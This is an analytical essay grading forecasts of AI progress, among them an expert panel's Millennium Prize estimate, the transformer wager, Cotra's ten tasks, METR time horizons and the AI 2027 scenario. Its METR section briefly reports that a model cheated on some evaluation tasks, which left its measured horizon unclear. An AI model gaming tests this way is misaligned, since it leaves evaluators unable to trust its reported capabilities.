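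Panelists' expectations of AI's impact by 2040 have risen somewhat. They rated it on a scale that runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first and eighth surveys, the average rating rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Most people's answers moved by less than a point.

The eighth survey also asked about AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. If both figures were one person's views, that person's chance of AGI by 2050 would be 40% (80% × 50%) and wouldn't reach 50% until about 2057.

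Summaries of the panel's results have drawn other complaints. The fifth survey included a question on when AI would outperform superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the full report tells "a very different story from the summary" the institute published with it. Good Judgment manages the pool of superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer. Even so, after the trouble over the 23%, readers should look up the full question before relying on a LEAP number. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth survey.

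### A Millennium Prize problem

The event predicted in one of the panel's boldest forecasts has already happened. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and only one had been solved at the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the answers of 277 experts. The last column shows the median forecast's Brier score if the question resolves yes.

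| By the end of | A quarter of experts gave no more than | Median | A quarter gave at least | Brier score of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 0.16 |

A year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a written proof and a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the result as showing that the equations can sometimes "blow up". According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), Clay poses the problem in four versions, and the proof covers the two that amount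 to a disproof.

#### How bad was the forecast?

The 60% figure looks fine by itself, but the event came so early that the other two look poor. If the 10% chance by the end of 2027 was spread evenly over the months, the median expert's forecast implied only about a 4% or 5% chance of the event by early September 2026.

The three rows of the table describe one event, so this is a single surprise, and events with a 5% chance do happen. It doesn't show that the panel is badly calibrated, or that 60% by 2040 was too low given what people knew in 2025. But it does favour the forecasters who gave higher probabilities. A tenth of the experts gave at least 44.5% by the end of 2027, more than four times the median expert's probability. Whether the same experts will be right about the next question is unknown.

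The median also didn't reflect how optimistic some experts were. A quarter of them gave at least 50% by 2030, but the median would still have been 20% if everyone in that quarter had said 21%. The mean would have been higher and, on this question, a better forecast.

The result surprised insiders too. On 1 September, after rumours that two of the problems had been solved, OpenAI set its new model to work on all six that remained. The effort grew to as many as 10,000 agents at once and took about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, as quoted by The Pioneer. If OpenAI's own staff didn't expect the result a week beforehand, a panel that answered a year earlier could hardly have predicted its timing well, and adding more outside experts would not have helped.

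#### The arguments behind the numbers

Experts who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". People later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. That problem was solved only about two months after the predicted period, but another company published the solution.

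Sceptics argued that the mathematics Olympiad was a poor guide because its problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Some thought that AI would need an entirely new architecture. One cited Clay's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. The point about the Olympiad was reasonable, but the conclusion was wrong. The argument about architecture is harder to judge because the model that found the proof was unreleased.

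Many sceptics also started from the base rate of one solution in 25 years. Laplace's rule converts that to a chance of about 7% a year that anyone would find a solution. As in the rule's other uses, the calculation left out how quickly the challengers were improving.

#### Whether the question has resolved

Many respondents also gave low numbers because of the prize rules. Clay can't award a prize until at least two years after publication, and the only previous award took more than seven, so they thought an award by 2027 or 2030 was almost impossible whatever AI achieved.

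The question can resolve yes without an award, however. Murphy and colleagues require credible reports from Clay that a solution was found by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. If people did the work with AI's help, five specialists vote on whether the AI's contribution was original and important, and whether the solution would probably have been impossible without it. If Clay produces no credible report, the question resolves no.

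The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) came out within days of the proof. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize, and the two-year wait after publication would last until September 2028 anyway. Someone who took the question to be about an award was therefore forecasting a different event, which can no longer happen by the end of 2027. Under the written criteria, the natural answer is yes for all three dates.

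A dispute over credit is unlikely to change that. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI began its effort only after it heard about closely related work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. Buckmaster and Alpöge also used AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, so AI contributed heavily on either account.

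### The wager on the transformer

Panels have mostly asked what AI will do. The best-known forecast about its architecture is a 2022 bet between the computer scientists Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle. Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 "a Transformer-like model" would still hold the state of the art in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing", and Rush bet against it.

Rush's doubts about the transformer were partly about hardware. In an October interview, Potts's *Podcast episode* (2022), Rush said that the transformer's designers had chosen its form of attention because it runs efficiently, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the fastest design on today's chips were also the cleverest. That is a reason to think better designs exist, but also to expect the transformer to last, because a cleverer rival would have to overcome its speed advantage.

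#### What counts as transformer-like

Anyone forecasting the bet has to guess how broadly "transformer-like" will be interpreted. A looped transformer almost certainly counts, because it reuses ordinary transformer blocks. So if the reports about Astra are right, the most debated architectural change of 2026 helps Frankle.

According to a trader on the prediction market who asked about mixture-of-experts models, Rush said they also count as transformers as long as their experts are transformers.

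Hybrids are less clear. Another trader raised Jamba, which mixes attention with layers of a recurrent design called Mamba. The only trader to reply, who was betting on yes, accepted combinations whose added parts would not count as breakthroughs by themselves. Qwen3-Next would be a harder case because it uses standard attention in only a quarter of its layers. Traders could dispute even a model with no standard attention, because some recurrent designs are mathematically equivalent to a simplified form of attention.

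Other questions define a new architecture differently. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* would count "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components" if the model was also much better in some important way. If a hybrid took the lead next week, this question and the wager could both resolve yes, so subtracting the price of one from 100% is not a valid way to estimate the other.

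#### Two crowds, two prices

The wager has a prediction market on Manifold and a separate question on Metaculus, which two users, will_aldred and elifland, wrote in May 2024.

| Date | Platform | People | Chance that a transformer-like model still leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus | 13 | 72% |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 126 | 56% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | 19 | 98% |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 129 | 64% |

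The 56% comes from Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, and Manifold showed 64% eight months later. On Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), the estimate rose from 72% to 90%, when there were 16 forecasters, and then to 98%. The last two rows give odds of 49 to 1 and less than 2 to 1 for the same event.

People read a market price as a probability because traders can profit by correcting a wrong price. Suppose a contract costs 64 cents and pays $1 if the transformer still leads. Anyone who is 98% sure of that outcome expects to gain 34 cents per contract, a 53% return in under nine months. In a busy market with real money, such people would keep buying until the price rose close to their estimate. They might stop slightly short because money tied up in a contract can't earn interest. At 5% a year, a 98% chance of a dollar in nine months is worth about 94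 cents. Lost interest therefore explains a gap of a few points between price and probability, but not a gap of 34 points.

Manifold uses play money, so traders gain little by correcting a mispriced contract. The total amount traded on the wager rose by only about 2,000 units between August 2025 and April 2026, twice what the site gives a new user. Some people also trade for amusement, including one who announced "strong principled reasons" for the price to stay at 50% for the next 24 hours.

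Both figures are fragile because they depend on few people. Only three more traders joined the Manifold market in those eight months, and at that rate a price can stay out of date for a long time. Its total of 129 traders counts everyone who has ever traded, including any who no longer follow it. On Metaculus, a handful of newcomers and some changed minds moved the estimate by 26 points. The market on a significant advance in architecture stood at 46% with just three traders.

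Unclear wording pushes prices towards the middle even when people agree about the technology. A forecaster might be 98% sure that models containing attention will lead, see a 30% chance that most of the leaders will be hybrids, and think the judges would reject a hybrid half the time. That forecaster should say 0.98 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5), or about 83%. One Manifold trader complained that the page describing the bet contained no actual details, and such doubts could keep a price low.

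Some markets word the question more carefully. In Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, the creator promised to resolve any result too close to call as yes, because nothing would clearly have overtaken the transformer. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* lists the parts that a transformer-like model must have, including self-attention, though its creator alone decides which model is the most capable. That market stood at 63% with about ten traders, so a detailed definition did not by itself produce a confident forecast.

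Some traders changed their minds for reasons that have held up. One who had bet against the transformer sold their position because they expected researchers to focus on reinforcement learning instead of searching for new architectures.

#### Where the wager stands

The bet ends in less than four weeks, and Frankle is very likely to win. No known model without attention leads any major language benchmark, and the changes that have been adopted in large models, such as looping and hybrid layers, keep at least part of the transformer. The leading American companies don't publish their designs in full, so a surprise disclosure could still cause a dispute, particularly if it revealed a model made mostly of recurrent layers. The proposition also doesn't specify which benchmarks count toward "most".

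Metaculus stops taking forecasts on 31 December and plans to resolve its question on 2 January. If the answer is yes, the Manifold price from April scores 0.13 and the Metaculus estimate from the previous November scores 0.0004. The smaller crowd on Metaculus would then have been much closer, with five months less information, though a single question can't show which platform is more accurate in general.

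## Predicting what agents will be able to do

The wager on the transformer will give one result after more than four years. Forecasters of AI agents have published sets of predictions, many due by the end of 2026, so their record builds up faster. Some gave each task a probability, some wrote a story with dated events, and some made long lists of predictions, with or without odds.

### Cotra's ten tasks

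In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report on biological anchors and now works at METR, named an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by 31 December and about a 20% chance for each harder one. Cotra published a self-assessment of these forecasts on the blog in mid-August (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

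| Field | Task | Chance | Verdict on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Playing games | Match a top player's win rate in a new card game, Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Logistics | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far from done |
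| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph request | 80% | Not done, but on track |
| Video | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not done, but possible by December |
| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel (a story with choices) as good as the worst ones that sell | 80% | Probably done |
| Designing games | Make a ten-hour text adventure or a visual novel that rivals a named favourite | 20% | Not done |
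| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Mathematics | Write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference could publish | 20% | Ambiguous, but done "in spirit" |

Cotra's probabilities imply that agents would do about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, four easier ones and one harder one. By August they had done two on a strict count (Pokémon and the Olympiad problem), four if the visual novel and the mathematics paper are included, and six if the birthday party and the short film are too.

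The two clear successes are easy to check. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Anthropic's Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. In July, several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad.

The other verdicts depend more on judgment. Nobody had documented an AI-run birthday party, though Cotra thought one might be possible with more setup and computing than anyone wants to pay for at a child's party. The visual novels on sale that are advertised as almost entirely AI-made probably took more human work than a one-paragraph request. Cotra gave credit anyway, guessing that a good agent could meet the strict test.

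Cotra also had Fable and OpenAI's Sol do much of the scoring, and they disagreed about the party. Fable first counted the short film as done, but when Cotra asked the models for the best examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. An AI grader can accept a product's advertising as evidence, so a person needs to check these verdicts.

The January wording for Slay the Spire 2 compared the agent with a top player. The August post lowered the standard to the level of a top player with 50 hours of practice, but agents were well short of both. Even with software written for the game, agents in one project won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher.

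Later events clearly affect only one verdict, the one on the mathematics paper. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, with a written proof. The mathematics is therefore not in doubt, and the only possible objection is that people may have helped with the writing.

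If the short film arrives by the end of December, as Cotra expected, the total will be exactly five milestones (four easier and one harder), which would give no sign of bad calibration. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, which fits a count that was already close to its year-end target in August.

Cotra did not automatically raise the probabilities of more extreme events as a result. The January post had given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance of a system better than the leading expert in every field. Neither has happened. Cotra pointed out that the ten tasks had to be easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. A good record on them is therefore weaker evidence about messier work.

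### A time horizon of 24 hours

Cotra's January forecasts also included a number. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimates it by giving agents tasks that people have also done and recording how long the people took. It then fits a curve on which longer tasks have lower odds of success:

odds of success = (H ÷ t)^k

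Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the agent's horizon, and k sets how steeply the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds are even. If k is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, of completing a three-hour task.

In January the longest measured horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would be slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Growth seemed to have sped up recently, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In a rough poll, about a dozen METR staff gave similar forecasts, averaging a 68% chance of passing 16 hours and a 29% chance of passing 32, which implies a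 median of about 22.

#### Why it soon looked too low

METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In March, Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why the forecast of 24 hours was no longer plausible. For it to come true, the horizon could double only once in the ten months after February. It would reach 32 hours if it doubled every seven months, METR's older estimate, and 68 hours if it doubled every four months. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

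The 12-hour figure was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But Cotra also had evidence that Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours.

*METR Time Horizons* (2026) put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. The forecast period has a year left, but METR's latest results show no slowdown on tasks that a program can check.

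#### What METR measured next

By summer, METR was running out of tasks that were long enough. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. In June, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon came to about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

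Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours is too high by the first method of counting and far too low by the other two. Cotra's 80th-percentile outcome, given in January, was a horizon of perhaps 40 hours, too long for METR to bound accurately. Progress seems to have gone at least that far, so the median was substantially wrong, but the full forecast allowed for something like what happened.

On 20 November METR published results from a new set of tasks, some far longer and more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models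 to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Using new tasks makes old forecasts harder to settle. When METR revised an earlier task suite in January, it accepted "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" in return for better tasks (METR, 2026). Cotra knew another change was coming and chose not to think too hard about its effect.

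#### Twelve minutes or several months

Even with fixed tasks, a horizon is a rough figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined METR's practice of treating the human times as exactly known. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A forecast of how fast horizons grow is therefore better supported than a forecast of a particular number of hours.

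Increasing the length of tasks that AI systems can complete is harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for them as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fitted a trend to the first increase would have expected the second too soon.

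The kind of work matters far more than these details. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take people months or years, when a program could easily check the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives much shorter task lengths, using figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. By Naam's reconstruction, METR's trend implied that on 1 September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. OpenAI's internal estimate was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's was about 9 minutes.

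Critics of Naam's comparison have raised the possibility that some of the internal tasks were impossible. If 15% were, an agent would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With k at 1 in the formula above, that would cut the measured horizon to a quarter of what it would be if every task were possible. If 19% were impossible, the horizon would fall to a twentieth, and above 20% no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length. A comparison at 50% reliability would be much less sensitive to this. Still, impossible tasks would explain the whole gap only if their share fell within a narrow range, and it is plausible that agents do worse on messy work than on tidy tests.

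Cotra doubts that horizons mean much beyond a few weeks of work. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide because each step depends on the one before, but a project that takes many months usually consists of smaller jobs that different people can do. If all long projects could be divided this way, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on a project of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

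### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents the team's expectations as a story that dates nearly every development. The team later graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), giving each measurable one a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

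For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June, but OpenAI only reached that valuation in October. Counting by months, two months of predicted growth took six, which gives a multiplier of about a third. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing Python software, the scenario expected scores to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

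The multiplier sometimes depended on which version of the forecast the team graded. The horizon for coding tasks at 80% reliability grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the team's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they originally published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw only the published curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast, though 1.04 is more useful for judging the model behind it.

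#### Two ways to average

The team averaged the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then combined the categories to get an overall figure of about 65%. Without this grouping, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The difference arises because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew roughly as expected. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would need to average only about 0.53 for a mean of 0.75. Grouping the predictions by category stops computing power from making up nearly half of the grade. The team prefers this because it considers most other categories more important for tracking AI progress, and its reasoning is sound. But giving every prediction equal weight would also be honest, and would produce a noticeably better result.

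The choice changes the dates the scenario implies. *AI 2027* has AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. If progress from April 2025 onward runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, that period falls between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would end around December 2028, and at 84%, around July 2028. The team also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it adjusted its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

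#### The claims without numbers

The team judged most of the qualitative claims to be on pace. Companies sold agents as personal assistants that struggled to find wide use, and specialised coding agents began to change programmers' work. The team also acknowledged some errors. The scenario had the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the real lead was closer to zero to two months. It also described a late-2025 model as "great at helping with AI research", but real models helped a lot with coding and much less with the rest of the research.

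Some of the other successes are weak evidence of forecasting skill. The scenario described companies training models to follow a written specification, which the team concedes was already happening when they published it. One reader objected to their claim about models being "frequently updated" because nobody had defined "frequently".

A tracker run by someone with no connection to the team divided the whole scenario into 53 predictions. About a year after publication, it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. Its headline figure was 51%, the share that were confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the emerging and untestable predictions would raise that to 27 of 31, or 87%, while counting only confirmed predictions would lower it to 26%. The "on track" ratings are themselves forecasts, because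 the predicted events haven't happened yet.

The tracker's most useful observation is that most capabilities had arrived later than predicted, but some security problems had arrived earlier. The average pace of 65% does not show this difference. In the scenario, an AI becomes a formidable hacker in early 2027 as a side effect of its other training. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year earlier.

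#### The 2026 updates

The team revised its dates repeatedly during 2026. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

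By August they had a method that avoids time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo used an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These inputs give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which points to May 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months, which surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested after an adjustment, would give November 2027. Nobody knows the inputs well. The surveys measure what employees believe, and METR's controlled study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought those figures were too low.

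The same update put reality at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November the estimate for one measure, how much AI was speeding up progress, rose above 100%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speed-up was 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario. They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI. All of these forecasters now expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. But METR had allowed for a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic had redacted the strongest evidence, so outsiders can't check the figure that changed these forecasts most.

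#### What a story can be wrong about

A grader can score a dated scenario on the error in each number and on whether events happen in the predicted order, and can compare it with a rival scenario or a simple trend line. The grader can't measure calibration, because the scenario assigns no probabilities. The team later explained in a note that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. If 2027 had a 20% chance and every other year had less, 2027 would be the most likely year but would still probably be wrong.

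Unlike the scenario, the team's separate forecasts include probabilities, so they can reveal errors that the scenario alone could not. In August, even the team's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. If METR's estimate is right, this was a serious underestimate, made by forecasters whom many people considered too bold.

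### Ren and Khoja's list

On 30 December 2025, Richard Ren and Adam Khoja, who work at the AI safety organisation CAIS, published *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, a list that avoids that problem. Every item has a percentage and a deadline, and most also have detailed criteria. Two of the deadlines have passed.

Ren and Khoja's first forecast was an 85% chance that a frontier system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had scored 95.5% by June, so the forecast came true, for a Brier score of 0.02. The AI Digest respondents had been too optimistic about this benchmark for 2025, but Ren and Khoja allowed eight more months and set a threshold only slightly higher than the respondents had predicted.

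The second was a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026 AI would "meaningfully outperform most trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events. This forecast is harder to settle, and Ren and Khoja do not appear to have announced a verdict. Under their criteria, it could resolve yes in several ways, such as an AI beating superforecasters who work without AI, or getting a better Brier score than a respected platform such as Metaculus on a representative set of questions. Beating most trained people is a lower standard than beating superforecasters, and Ren and Khoja don't say in their criteria who decides whether a set of questions is representative. The forecast will score 0.16 if it resolves yes and 0.36 if it resolves no.

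Ren and Khoja meant this forecast as a challenge to AI Snake Oil, which had predicted that the milestone wouldn't be reached for at least a decade. Missing their deadline would hardly prove AI Snake Oil right, since the milestone could still arrive in 2027, a year later than Ren and Khoja forecast but most of a decade earlier than AI Snake Oil predicted.

A third forecast came true long before its deadline. Ren and Khoja gave a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027 agents would succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 passed that level within two months of the forecast's publication, though the lower end of its confidence interval was below eight hours. The later model GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 11 hours even with all its cheating counted as failure.

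Another forecast, with a deadline this month, gave a 40% chance that an AI would be able to watch a video of a chess game and reliably spot touch-move violations, in which a player touches one piece and moves another. For the answer to count as yes, people must have had ample opportunity to look for games that fool the system. Even if such a system appeared tomorrow, little time would be left for that test.

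Ren and Khoja's careful wording helps most on questions like Cotra's about a mathematics paper. They gave an 85% chance that by the end of 2029 an AI would write a number theory paper good enough for *Annals of Mathematics*. They named a mathematician, Daniel Litt, to judge it, ruled out detailed guidance, and capped the computing cost at $100,000 a paper. Litt could then settle any dispute over who explained the proof.

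Ren and Khoja's 22 nearer-term forecasts, with deadlines up to 2033, have an average probability of 72%, so about 16 should come true. Only three are below 50%. Ren and Khoja acknowledge that the questions are quite correlated, so the final count will mainly test their belief that progress will stay fast.

### A sceptic's list for 2027

Taylor Lunt, a programmer, wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) in response to *AI 2027*. Lunt gives no probabilities and calls the predictions guesses, but expected to be proved right by Christmas 2027. Although the predictions have a year left to run, several can already be compared with events.

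| Prediction for the end of 2027 | Evidence so far | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| People broadly acknowledge that language models are reaching a plateau | METR finds continued exponential growth on checkable tasks | Looks wrong |
| AI makes no important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem | Wrong |
| AI is not meaningfully improving itself | METR estimates that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress | Probably wrong |
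| AI does not fully automate AI research | People still do much of it | Holding |
| Models reason in text, not neuralese | Depends on whether looping in Astra counts | Disputed |
| Agents stay on task much longer without supervision, especially on simple, well-specified tasks | Agents complete very large software projects | Right |
| AI can beat a wide variety of video games it hasn't played before | Fable finished a Pokémon game, but agents struggle with Slay the Spire 2 | On track |

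Most of Lunt's full list predicts that something won't happen, so the failures are more informative than the successes.

Lunt also predicted that AI would not substantially speed up software projects, and put the benefit to Lunt's own programming at less than 25%. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a relevant small trial, which randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

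The trial had no group working without AI. But if Fable 5 made people at most 1.25 times as fast as they would be without AI, Opus 4.6 must have made them about 30% slower. That is hard to believe, because Cotra found Opus 4.6 so impressive. The script had an obvious measure of success, its running time, so the gain on ordinary projects could be much smaller.

Results on more ordinary work support Lunt better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This is also a reason for caution about Ren and Khoja's forecast, which gave a 65% chance that by the end of 2027 companies would have AI workers they could take on like new staff and leave to work alone for weeks.

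Lunt's reasons should be graded separately from the list. Lunt distinguishes shallow thinking, which covers recall and step-by-step logic, from deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes new connections, and argues that transformers are too wide and too short for deep thinking. Lunt also writes that a model loses its working memory after every token, but attention can look up stored results from earlier tokens.

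On this theory, research mathematics should have stayed out of reach until companies changed the architecture, but today's public models still write out their reasoning one token at a time. The unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof may have a different design. The failures that METR found in November suggest another dividing line, which is whether a program can check the work. Designing a useful evaluation is probably not a deeper problem than Navier–Stokes, but no program can check whether the design is good.

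## Which way the errors run, and how to correct a published number

Lunt underestimated AI in mathematics, while the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey overestimated it in coding. If such errors mostly ran in one direction, readers could correct for them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve.

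### Todd's comparison

In Todd's judgment, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, as superforecasters had in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were almost the only people who were too optimistic, and only slightly. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

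The method is informal. Todd takes published forecasts, compares each with the latest figure, and judges which group did best. Many of the forecasts are single numbers, not probabilities, so a Brier score can't rank the groups.

Todd also reviewed forecasts made for the LEAP panel in August 2025. One was that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

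Extending the trend would not have predicted that. The best score rose by 0.78 in log-odds during 2025, and another rise of that size would have brought it to about 60% by the end of 2026. Todd's forecast was lower than this trend implied, and the trend then sped up.

Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too little progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

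Todd's record looks better if we consider the number of misses rather than their size. Of five formal forecasts, two were far too low (FrontierMath and a programming benchmark) and three are within Todd's stated ranges so far. If these were LEAP's usual 50% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would also get about three out of five. One of the three, on revenue, may turn out to be too high.

The largest miss in Todd's comparison was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. That was roughly 28 years too late. Todd had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86.

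### A comparison that found the opposite

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded 12 public predictions about 2025 and found that nine were too optimistic about the pace of AI, one was too pessimistic, one was right and one was partly right. Elon Musk, for example, had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Another forecaster expected a score of 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, but the best model got 37.2%.

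Taylor warns that people who make striking predictions about next year tend to expect a lot from AI. Deadlines also affect which errors we can see. When a near deadline passes without the predicted advance, we know the forecast was too early, but a forecast for 2030 or 2054 can so far be proved wrong only if the advance has already happened, which makes the forecast too late.

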